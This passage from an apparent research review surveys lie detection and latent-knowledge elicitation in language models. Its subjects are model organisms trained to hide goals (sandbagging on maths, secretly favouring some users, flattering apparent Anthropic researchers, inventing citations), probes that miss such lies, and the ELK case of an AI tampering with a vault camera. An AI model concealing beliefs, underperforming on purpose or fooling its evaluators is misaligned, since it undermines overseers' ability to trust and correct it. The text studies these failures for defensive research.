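Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of open-weight model organisms and found little evidence that most of them believed the opposite of what they said. The original researchers had often checked only the models' behaviour. Llama 3.3 70B, the usual starting point for these models, also gives unreliable answers about itself. Before being trained as a model organism, it falsely admitted to hidden traits, such as inventing citations, in 17.5% to 20% of its answers to questions about them. Two newer Qwen models did so in at most 2.5% of their answers.

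They therefore trained 13 model organisms of their own, starting from Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B. There were seven types:

- two secretly assume that the user is a woman or a man;
- one deliberately underperforms on maths questions in English;
- one avoids helping with requests that could increase animal suffering;
- one gives only positive feedback to people who seem to be Anthropic researchers;
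- one invents citations when answering questions about AI safety;
- one subtly favours itself in comparisons with other models.

One of the 14 possible combinations did not lie consistently enough to use.

To create each organism, they wrote a system prompt describing the hidden behaviour and recorded the original model's reasoning and answers to about 2,000 questions under that prompt. Another model made small corrections to the transcripts. They then removed the prompt and trained the model on the transcripts, which taught it to reason openly about the hidden behaviour but deny it in its answers. For example, when a user asked for a French translation of "Yesterday I went to the bakery", one organism reasoned that the user was female and wrote "je suis allée", with the feminine ending. When asked directly about the user's gender, it reasoned that it knew but should deny it, and said it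 had no information.

They verified belief mainly by discarding transcripts in which the reasoning showed no clear sign of it. But they had trained the models to write such reasoning, so it might not have reflected how the models reached their answers. They therefore tested the gender and maths organisms on new tasks that did not ask about the hidden belief but to which it was relevant. The Qwen 3.5 gender organisms assumed the intended gender in 60% of cases on average, and the Qwen 3.6 ones in 78%. The best earlier organism in the comparison did so in 49%. The maths organisms were given disguised problems, such as a hedge-fund interview puzzle. On 94% of these problems, they reasoned about underperforming.

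These results make a simple reflex less likely. But both tests counted signs of the belief in the model's written reasoning, which training had taught directly. The translation is better evidence because the belief changes what the model does for the user.

### Prompted lies and trained lies

Cooney and colleagues tested four detectors:

- A chain-of-thought judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, read the model's reasoning and answer, but not its system prompt, and rated how likely it was to be lying.
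- The Apollo probe, which Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues developed, was a classifier trained on activations from factual statements under honest and deceptive instructions.
- The Did-You-Lie probe examined the model's activations as it answered a follow-up question about whether it had lied.
- The unrelated-questions classifier used the probabilities the model gave to "yes" and "no" on 50 questions that had nothing to do with the suspected lie.

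They first tested the detectors on 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, using prompts that told or encouraged the models to lie about trivia. They kept only questions that a model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. All four detectors tended to do better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71. They then tested the detectors on the 13 organisms. The table gives median balanced accuracy and median AUROC, both of which would be 0.5 for guessing. AUROC measures how often a detector scores a random lie above a random honest answer.

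| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The chain-of-thought judge did best on the organisms, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. Cooney and colleagues attribute this partly to having kept only transcripts in which the lie left visible signs in the reasoning. On prompted lies by Llama 3.3 70B, the judge scored only 0.53.

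The Apollo probe is better than its near-chance balanced accuracy suggests. It still tended to score lies above honest answers, but the threshold for flagging an answer no longer separated the two well. Cooney and colleagues had set that threshold so that 1% of answers to ordinary requests would be flagged.

Training also can't explain all of the lower scores. Cooney and colleagues gave an ordinary Qwen model the system prompts about the user's gender instead of training it to keep the secret. The Apollo probe and the unrelated-questions classifier still scored only 0.50 and 0.51. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85, so training probably explains why it did worse on the trained gender organisms. The other two detectors seem to do badly on this type of lie with or without training.

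The choice of threshold also inflated an earlier result. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that the Apollo probe caught 96% of lies in a role-play test while flagging 1% of honest replies. Cooney and colleagues found that the released code calculated the threshold from individual token scores instead of the average score for each reply. Correcting this reduced the share of lies caught to 73.2%.

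### Identical denials, one honest and one false

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, report much better results. They say that a model believes a statement in a given context if it meets at least one of three criteria:

- **Contextual evidence:** the conversation contains clear evidence for the statement, such as a tool result that states it.
- **Neutral elicitation:** the model very probably asserts the statement once researchers remove a pressure that they would expect to make it say the opposite.
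- **Training-instilled belief:** the model performs well on training text that it could not have predicted well without internalising the statement.

These criteria are practical, but each can fail. A model may not believe implausible claims in its prompt. Removing the pressure may change the belief, as the Gemini experiment suggests. It is hard to show that good performance in training required a belief, because separate learned responses might have been enough. None of the criteria requires researchers to identify an internal state, so they fit dispositionalism and interpretationism better than representationalism.

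Hollinsworth and colleagues trained probes on 163,016 transcripts, nearly all of which a reader could label from the text alone. They tested the probes on lies that no reader could identify this way. In one test, two model organisms denied having the same hidden goal. Only one had it, so only its denials were lies. With the reasoning removed, the probe separated the two sets of denials with an AUROC of 99.5%. At a threshold set in advance, it flagged 94% of the lies and 3% of the honest denials.

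The text of the denials can't explain this result, but the two organisms were trained differently, and a side effect of training might have separated their activations. A further test makes this less likely. Hollinsworth and colleagues had trained one model to steer enterprise customers towards a fictional company, Bird Labs, when they asked about graphics processors, but to behave normally with free users. Only one line of the system prompt identified the type of user. The model's weights were the same in both cases, yet when it denied having the goal, the probe flagged 94% of the denials to enterprise customers and only 2% of those to free users. The probe might still have detected that a secret goal was active rather than that the model believed its statement was false. This would matter for the strong hope, but much less for the weak one.

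#### The maths organism

Seven of the eight organisms that Hollinsworth and colleagues tested came from Cooney and colleagues. The probe did worst on the one that underperforms at maths, with an AUC of 63%. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that this model may not have believed it had the goal when they asked about it. The AUC rose to 93% when the previous turn contained an example of the model underperforming.

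Yet this was the type of organism for which Cooney and colleagues' held-out test gave the highest figure, 94%. The two results may concern different beliefs. A model could conclude in one conversation that it should get a particular problem wrong, without believing in another that it generally gets problems wrong. But if researchers explain a detector's misses by saying that the model had no belief, they are assuming that the detector is right, which is what the test was meant to check. The experiment with the added example gives their explanation some independent support. However, the example also put evidence against the denial into the conversation, and the probe had learned in training to detect contradictions of that kind.

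#### Why the two studies differ

On the seven shared organisms, with the reasoning left in the transcript, Hollinsworth and colleagues' main probe had a median AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.75 for the Did-You-Lie probe. Their probe reads six layers and every token of the last exchange, while the Did-You-Lie probe reads one layer at one token. Their own single-layer probes scored between 0.74 and 0.86 at the four deeper layers they tried, so reading more of the model explains between half the gap and all of it. They did not separate the effects of the other differences, such as the training data and the honest answers used for comparison.

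Part of the apparent disagreement comes from how the studies measure success. Hollinsworth and colleagues' probe caught a median of 40% of lies across all eight organisms, with the reasoning removed and the threshold set to flag about 2% of honest denials. This corresponds to a balanced accuracy of roughly 0.7, only a little above the 0.65 that Cooney and colleagues reported. The newer probe ranks lies much better, but it still falls far short of the strong hope for most of these models.

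A much simpler method did about as well as the probe, with a median AUROC of 0.913 compared with 0.908. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked each model whether it had responded truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to "no" and "yes". A dispositionalist would count a greater tendency to admit the lie as direct evidence of belief, and in this test the activations provided little further information.

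*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) points to another cause of disagreement. In an analysis of 2,000 probes, the design of the system prompt explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, more than the training data or the choice of layer. Choosing the best single probe raised the AUC by 0.032, while choosing the best one in hindsight for each type of deception raised it by 0.108. These probes did not isolate an internal signal common to all lies, if one exists.

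Obedience can also distort a lie detector's results. Von Klinski and colleagues told a model to put its answer in square brackets, then compared a correct answer in round brackets with a wrong answer in square ones. On Llama, all but one of the earlier probes scored below chance, and the exception was unreliable in other tests. A detector that measures obedience instead of honesty might also miss a model that lies because it was trained to.

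### False denials of knowledge in Liars' Bench

Liars' Bench, a dataset that Kretschmar and colleagues released in 2025, contains 72,863 lies and honest replies from four open models. Several of its labels depend on comparing a model's answers across contexts. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) explains that a reply counts as a lie if researchers told the model to deceive and it gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise gets right.

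Some of the labels are doubtful. In another part of the dataset, models are pressured to give wrong answers to questions about hazardous topics. When Cooney and colleagues had another model check the Llama replies in that part, it disagreed with the answer key for 34% of the replies labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled as honest. If the answer key is wrong, a reply labelled as a lie may be true.

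*The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on a different problem, found in the hardest part of Liars' Bench, where models deny knowing the answers to hazardous questions that they can answer in other contexts. A judge that reads only the transcript can't tell whether "I do not know the answer" is a lie, because that depends on whether the model knows the answer.

In Llama 3.3 70B, a standard probe at layer 20 had an AUROC of 0.109 on these lies, so it ranked most of them as more honest than the honest answers. The same method scored 0.936 at layer 40, but checking only whether a reply denies knowledge scored nearly as high, at 0.916, because most of the lies are denials and most of the honest answers are not. Even at layer 40, the probe flagged none of the 139 lies when its threshold allowed false alarms on 1% of ordinary answers.

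Al Zami and colleagues therefore compared lies and honest denials with identical wording. They also built a "knowledge direction" from 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, writing the same denial after every question:

*w* = (average activation when the denial is false) − (average activation when the denial is true)

To check whether any success was luck, they compared it with 1,000 random directions. The last column shows the score that only 2.5% of these directions exceeded.

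| Model | Knowledge direction (AUROC) | Upper limit for random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.793 | 0.733 |
| Mistral | 0.840 | 0.755 |
| Qwen | 0.602 | 0.584 |
| Gemma | 0.585 | 0.622 |

The Gemma test included only 34 lies, too few to support a firm conclusion. For Llama and Mistral, the results suggest that activations during a denial carry some information about whether the model knows the answer. But the lies and honest denials followed different questions, so the direction may partly reflect the kind of question. A representationalist would also want to know whether the model uses this information in producing the denial.

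### Why a detector at one layer may be fragile

A linear lie detector's score is a sum, like a truth probe's, so additive recall may help explain why lie detectors work in some settings and fail in others. In this example with invented numbers, the detector raises an alarm if the total is above 2. For simplicity, it uses the same direction at both layers.

| Contribution to the score | Added at layer | Prompted lie | Trained lie |
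|---|---|---|---|
| The recalled fact | 15 | 1 | 1 |
| The instruction to lie | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| The learned tendency to hide the fact | 30 | 0 | 2 |
| Total at layer 20 | | 3 | 1 |
| Total at layer 40 | | 3 | 3 |

At layer 20, the detector catches the prompted lie but misses the trained one because it relies on the instruction to lie, which the trained model doesn't receive. The model has recalled the same fact in both cases. At layer 40 the detector catches both lies, but we can't tell from the total score whether the model believes its statement to be false or is only following an instruction. Redundant recall could cause further problems, since training might leave one route to the fact in place and add another that shifts the score in the opposite direction.

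This explanation is an inference that none of these studies tests. It fits the change between layers 20 and 40 in Llama and the better results from probes that read several layers, but the same results could arise if probes at different layers learned to detect different things. Researchers could test the explanation by splitting a detector's score into contributions from each component, as Chughtai and colleagues did for logits, before and after training a model to lie.

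Reading every layer would not help if the model's lies have no internal state in common. Smith and colleagues compare this possibility to a chess program that, like Dennett's, has a tendency nothing inside it represents. An interpretationist could still describe such a model as lying, but a probe might have nothing to detect.

### Which false statements are lies

The accounts of belief agree on some cases and disagree on others. The table uses Cooney and colleagues' condition that the model must know, during the conversation in which it makes a statement, that the statement is false.

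| Case | Representationalism | Dispositionalism | Interpretationism |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trained reflex:** the model says the sky is green when asked, but describes it as blue in other tasks | Not a lie, if the information that the sky is blue plays no part in the answer | In between: it acts like a believer in a blue sky elsewhere, but not here | Not a lie: a learned response explains the answer better than a belief and a motive do |
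| **Hidden belief used in tasks:** the model translates as if the user is female, but denies knowing the user's gender | A lie, if the state that guides the translation is also active during the denial | A lie: the model acts on the belief and conceals it when asked | A lie: the belief and a wish to conceal it explain both the translation and the denial |
| **Belief shown only in reasoning:** the model writes that its answer is false, but nothing else it does reflects this | A lie, if the written belief helps to produce the answer; not if the reasoning is only a learned script | In between: it has one of the dispositions of a believer, but few of the others | Probably a lie, unless a learned script predicts the reasoning and the answer equally well |
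| **Fact known under one phrasing only:** the model can name Tom Cruise's mother, but says it doesn't know who her son is | Not a lie, if the model can't retrieve the fact from her name | Not a lie: it is an in-between believer without the disposition to answer this question | Not a lie: failure to recall the fact explains the answer better than concealment does |

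## Proofs and experiments on eliciting latent knowledge

A lie detector tests a statement that a model has already made. People would often rather have the model report honestly to begin with, especially about things they can't check. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) sets out the problem of how to get such reports, which researchers usually call ELK.

### The diamond and the two reporters

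"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" uses a vault that protects a diamond as its main example. An AI system operates the vault's many devices, and the owner watches the diamond through a camera. The system relies on a predictor, a model that predicts what the camera will show next, given the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions. The system searches through many sequences and carries out the one whose predicted footage people would rate best. But some sequences are too complicated for people to follow, and the best-rated one might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera.

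Christiano and colleagues think the predictor would "know" about the tampering, because otherwise it couldn't predict the footage accurately. They consider training a reporter, an added part of the model that draws on the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People can supply reliable training answers only for situations they understand, so they have to hope the reporter will also answer honestly about situations they don't.

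Two different reporters would do perfectly in this training. The direct translator puts what the predictor has inferred about the diamond into human terms. The human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from the footage and gives that answer.

| Situation | Is the diamond there? | What a person would conclude | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing happens | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
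| A thief takes it in full view | No | No | No | No |
| A thief leaves a perfect fake | No | Yes | No | Yes |

If the training data contains only situations like the first two, both reporters get the same score, and nobody knows which one training will produce. If it also contains situations like the third, labeled with people's mistaken answers, the human simulator scores better.

One possible remedy is for a person to operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label the footage. The operator knows which software flaw their plan exploited, so a reporter that simulates an ordinary observer would get some answers wrong. But training could still produce a reporter that simulates a careful observer who checks for every flaw a person could think of. That reporter would fail only when the AI used an attack that no person would understand, which is when people most need an honest answer.

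### What counts as knowledge

Christiano and colleagues imagine a predictor that represents the world as a Bayesian network, a set of linked variables with probabilities for their values. They assume that people also have such a network, but with different variables. A person might have one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's pack". The predictor might instead have a separate variable for each point in space, representing what is there, so the direct translator would have to search these points for the diamond. Christiano and colleagues accept that a real model would be messier and might use rules of thumb, or different models of the world for different situations.

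They don't define knowledge, and they leave it to human judgment whether a model "really knew" something. But they list conditions that would together make a strong case that it did. Some feature of the model's computation must reliably track the fact, this tracking must be part of why the model predicts well, and the same feature must also help the model in the case at hand. These conditions come close to what representationalists require, since they concern an internal state and what that state does. Most truth probes haven't met them. None of the conditions requires the feature to be in one place, so distributed storage alone wouldn't prevent a model from meeting them.

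### The impossibility theorem

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues formalize the worry about the two reporters as a theorem. They describe a model's situation with a causal influence diagram, a graph whose arrows show which variables affect others. The variables represent facts about the world, the model's decisions, and its training reward.

Their main example is an AI weather reporter that answers questions using measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind speed. Sunshine affects the measurements, so the diagram has arrows from sunshine to each of them. Arrows also run from the measurements and the question to the model's answer. No arrow runs from sunshine to the reward, because the developers have no record of the sunshine to check the answer against.

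A second diagram represents what the model believes about the same situation, and it may be wrong. An answer about a variable *Y* is truthful if it matches the actual value of *Y*. It is honest if the model considers no other value more probable:

P(*Y* = answer | what the model observes) ≥ P(*Y* = *y* | what the model observes), for every possible value *y*

These are the probabilities in the model's own diagram. In another example, a football referee relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time. When the linesmen wrongly report that a player is offside, the referee's call is honest but not truthful. A second referee, who wrongly suspects the linesmen of taking bribes, also makes an honest call when overruling a correct report.

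For a capable enough model with enough information, honest and truthful answers are the same, so rewarding true answers seems a good way to train for honesty. The theorem shows why this may fail. Let *D* be the model's answer and *E* the evaluator's conclusion about the right answer. Two possible goals for the model are

- truth goal: 1 if *D* is the most probable value of *Y* given the observations, otherwise 0;
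- evaluator goal: 1 if *D* = *E*, otherwise 0.

The proof then has four steps.

1. In training, the evaluator never makes a mistake, so the same answers are best for both goals.
2. In at least one situation outside training, the evaluator would be wrong, and there the two goals require different answers.
3. Take a model that pursues the evaluator goal perfectly in every situation. It also does perfectly in training, but outside training it will sometimes give an answer it considers false.
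4. If the training method has no preference among models that do perfectly in training, it may produce this one instead of an honest one.

Friedl and colleagues call the dishonest model an evaluation simulator, because the evaluator needn't be human. They also prove the stronger result that if the evaluator makes mistakes that the model can learn to predict, *every* model that does as well as possible in training is dishonest. Random mistakes needn't have this effect.

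The main theorem is weaker than the paper's title suggests. It shows that this kind of training can't guarantee honesty, but not how likely dishonesty is. It also assumes that the model and the developers describe the world with the same variables, which makes translating between them easy. Real models may use different variables, which would only make honesty harder to guarantee.

Economists know how to reward forecasters so that they earn the most by reporting their real probabilities. Friedl and colleagues explain that this doesn't solve the problem, because the reward depends on finding out what happened and gives the forecaster a reason to be honest only while someone is offering it. Developers want a model that stays honest even when no reward depends on its answer.

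### Methods that look inside the model

The theorem covers training that depends only on what a model does. Methods that examine a model's internals fall outside it, because they can favour one of two models that give identical answers. Christiano and colleagues had already considered several such methods. In one, developers favour the simplest reporter, reasoning that translating a few concepts is simpler than simulating a whole person. But translation may become more complicated as the predictor grows, while simulating a person doesn't, so the human simulator could eventually be the simpler reporter.

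Developers could also penalise a reporter for using results from late in the predictor's computation. The direct translator can answer as soon as the predictor has computed that a theft will happen, whereas the human simulator seems to need the predicted footage. But a robber might tamper with the camera first and only later decide whether to steal the diamond. A reporter could then infer from the tampering that no person would notice a theft, and answer "Yes, the diamond is there" before the predictor had computed whether the robber would take it.

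Truth probes also examine the model's internal states, but the theorem's reasoning may still apply to them, because "what the labellers would conclude" may fit the training labels as well as "true" does. Contrast-consistent search needs no labels but has a similar problem. To tell the two properties apart, researchers would need evidence of what the model uses the probed state for.

In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested methods that need no labels, as well as methods that train on easy questions and rely on generalisation to hard ones. No method, including new ones that combined the two approaches, reliably did well on their three realistic challenges.

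### Models trained to keep a secret

As with lie detectors, researchers can score an elicitation method only if they already know what the model is hiding. In 2023, Alex Mallen and colleagues introduced "quirky" language models, which they trained to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Probes on the models' middle layers could often still recover the right answers.

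In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a secret while denying that they knew it. Some models gave hints about a secret word, such as "gold", without writing it. Others gave advice that assumed the user was either female or male. A third type followed an encoded instruction in the prompt without revealing it. A smaller model then tried to guess each secret with the help of various elicitation methods.

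One of the simplest and most successful methods was to write the beginning of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and let the model continue. This method and a similar one, in which the model wrote the user's next message, had success rates above 90% for the user's gender and the encoded instruction. Methods that read activations also helped with these secrets, but less. Almost no method worked for the secret word when the prompts asked for it directly.

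Cywiński and colleagues suggest that activation-based methods did worse because a model doesn't need to recall its secret to refuse to reveal it. The secret would then be present in the activations during only some conversations, even though the model could use it whenever it gave hints. In an earlier version of the study, the training data for the word and gender models contained no unrelated conversations, which biased the models' activations towards the secret and made the activation-based methods unrealistically effective.

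### Putting activations into words

An activation oracle is a language model that answers ordinary questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained oracles by giving copies of a model a question together with some placeholder tokens. At each placeholder, they added an activation *v* from the model under study to the oracle's own vector *h*, after scaling it to the same length:

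new *h* = *h* + ‖*h*‖ × (*v* / ‖*v*‖)

The training set had about a million examples. In some, the oracle classified a statement as true or false, or a review as positive or negative. In others, it predicted the words before or after the activations. The oracle identified the secret word in Cywiński and colleagues' models 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that read activations. For the encoded instruction, the figures were 59% and 52%.

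Later tests found serious problems with these tools. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that their answers are often too vague to be proved wrong, and that they confidently make up details when asked for specifics. An oracle can also base its answer on nearby text it reconstructs from the activations, or on its own knowledge. Relying on its own knowledge is especially a problem for factual questions, because an oracle that reads the activations at "Colosseum" and answers "Italy" may have supplied the location itself.

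Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, reduced some of these problems with better training questions and activations from several layers. Their oracle's overall score, adjusted for chance, rose from 0.244 to 0.435. On the secret-word task, the oracle's single answers were right 46.6% of the time. When the researchers asked ten times and accepted only answers that at least eight attempts agreed on, 94.3% of the accepted answers were right, but only 19.4% of cases passed this filter.

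An oracle's performance also depends on how many of the model's activations it reads. When Bauer and colleagues asked the original oracle why a model was about to abandon a line of reasoning, it scored 1.26 out of 5 using the last token's activation and 2.10 using those of the last 50 tokens. As with probes, a poor result from one position is weak evidence that the information is missing.

Another way to make oracles more reliable is to give them a list of possible answers to score. This worked best of the five methods that Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026) compared in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*. It would suit a question about the user's gender, but it's less useful when developers don't know what a model might be hiding.

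In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) found that oracles got worse at finding a secret when they were trained on activations from a model that had it. In their clearest case, an ordinary oracle named the secret word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on models with other secrets and 35% for oracles trained on a model with the same secret. Probes could still find the word inside the oracles that failed to report it. Perhaps these oracles had learned to ignore whatever was present in every training example.

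Bersia and Gaintseva's 94% is much higher than Karvonen and colleagues' 21%, but the tests differed. The 94% comes from models trained only on the word game and includes activations from when the models were giving hints. Karvonen and colleagues' models had been trained mostly on unrelated conversations and were asked for the secret directly.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced natural language autoencoders, which don't need labelled answers. One part describes an activation in words, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description. But accurate rebuilding doesn't guarantee an accurate description. In *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, an autoencoder that began training with implausible descriptions rebuilt activations almost as well as the others,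 although 99.3% of its statements were implausible. The two parts can apparently use false sentences as a code.

### Logging a system's attitudes

In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), researchers directly asked an oracle whether a model believed it was in evaluation or in deployment, and compared the logits of the two answers. If "evaluation" scores higher, the model may believe that someone is testing it, or the idea of a test may merely be active.

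Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that AI safety depends on knowing which propositions a system represents and what attitudes it has towards them. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active in a system, it could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Knowing the complete proposition isn't enough either, because a system that represents a war might believe that one has started or aim to start one. Chalmers therefore proposes "thought logging", a long-term project to build systems that record an AI's most relevant propositional attitudes over time, such as what it believes, wants to be true, or supposes for the sake of argument.

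Occurrent beliefs suit a log well because they come and go with the activations. Standing beliefs are harder to log. Chalmers, like Beckmann, locates them in the weights, so a full log would have to list them all at once. The list would have no obvious end if it included implicit beliefs, such as the belief that there are fewer than ten planets. Chalmers asks only for the most relevant attitudes, but relevance depends on what the system is doing, so in practice a log would probably record standing beliefs only when the system used them.

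### Whether an answer exists before the question

Additive recall suggests that a model may not have an answer until the prompt asks for it. When the model has read only "The Colosseum", subject enrichment has already added information that favours both "Italy" and "Rome". The model begins to favour countries in general only when the prompt asks for a country. Until then, the activations may contain the information needed to work out the answer but not the answer itself, so it helps to distinguish stored, computable and computed knowledge.

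| | What the model has before the question | Example | What eliciting it involves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored knowledge | Weights that will produce the answer when something prompts recall | The Colosseum's country, while the model is working on a soup recipe | Triggering recall |
| Computable knowledge | Enough stored knowledge to work out the answer, but no answer yet | Whether the Colosseum is farther north than the Taj Mahal, if the model has never compared them | Getting the model to reason |
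| Computed knowledge | Activations that already carry the answer | The predictor's finding that a thief will swap the diamond | Reporting or reading out the result |

An experiment by Karvonen and colleagues shows how hard it can be to distinguish stored knowledge from computed knowledge. They trained models on facts about 100 invented people, such as each person's favourite food. They then gave the models only the words "My name is" and a name, and asked the oracle about that person. For the open models, the oracle was right about 14% of the time, compared with 5% for an untrained copy. Yet the trained models themselves correctly answered more than 80% of open-ended questions about these people. The oracle may have missed information in the activations, or the models may not have recalled the food because the prompt didn't ask about it. Researchers could test this by mentioning food in the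 prompt and checking whether the oracle improves.

The same models did little better than chance on yes-or-no questions, which suggests that their stored knowledge was fragmented.

To compare prompts more directly, Bersia and Gaintseva took the difference between the activations of a secret-keeping model and those of the original model, and checked which words it favoured. The difference strongly favoured the secret word when cooperative models gave hints, but some results were near chance when models refused to reveal the word or discussed something else. Probes classified the secrets almost perfectly even on unrelated topics, but each model had only one secret, so the probes may have been identifying the model rather than its secret.

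The diamond example is persuasive because the predictor seems to have already computed whether the diamond is still there. But it might be able to predict the footage without doing so. If a thief makes the camera replay old footage, the predictor only needs to predict that the replay will continue. Whether the diamond is still there would then be computable at most, and the model would first work it out in response to the reporter's question.

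The impossibility theorem does not account for this difference. Friedl and colleagues assume that a model makes the best possible use of its picture of the world, so it always has a probability for every variable. This assumption simplifies the proof, but a real model could honestly say that it had not worked something out.

### What there is to elicit on each account

For representationalists, computed knowledge is the best target because the model contains a relevant state, and the direct translator would report what that state represents. Stored knowledge is a less certain target. If the model has only separate contributions towards several answers, a reporter must learn to combine them from answers that people have labelled. The result could be correct even if the model didn't already believe it, much as a probe could identify the maker of the Volvo B58 by weighting Gemma's cues differently.

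Dispositionalists would look for a pattern in what the predictor does. Developers could ask it to predict what the camera would show if a jeweller tested the stone. If it predicted that the jeweller would find a fake, it would have one of the dispositions that come with believing the diamond is gone, whatever the reporter's output. Such tests don't require finding a stored answer, but asking a new question may create the disposition it was meant to reveal.

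The theorem's dishonest model is a harder case for this account. The proof uses a model that represents the world correctly, including which of the evaluator's conclusions are wrong. But if the model only ever repeats what the evaluator would conclude, then on this account it has a hidden belief only if that belief shows in some other task. Most deployed models have other tasks, so this objection limits how the theorem applies more than it undermines the theorem.

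Interpretationists disagree about what evidence an interpreter may use. As Chalmers explains, Donald Davidson's interpreter may use only behaviour, while David Lewis's may use every physical fact about the believer. Davidson's interpreter couldn't distinguish the two reporters by their training answers, but could by their answers about a perfect fake. Lewis's could also examine the activations before seeing those answers.

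In other cases, there may be nothing to elicit beyond the best interpretation of what the model knows. Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI that attributes flu to viruses, questioned by people who attribute it to miasma, or bad air. Suppose ten guests fall ill after a party and these people ask whether there was miasma. The AI should say yes if the cause was the real process that people call miasma, and no if someone poisoned the guests. It needn't have had any belief about miasma before the question, so its answer would be a good translation of what it knew about viruses and poison.
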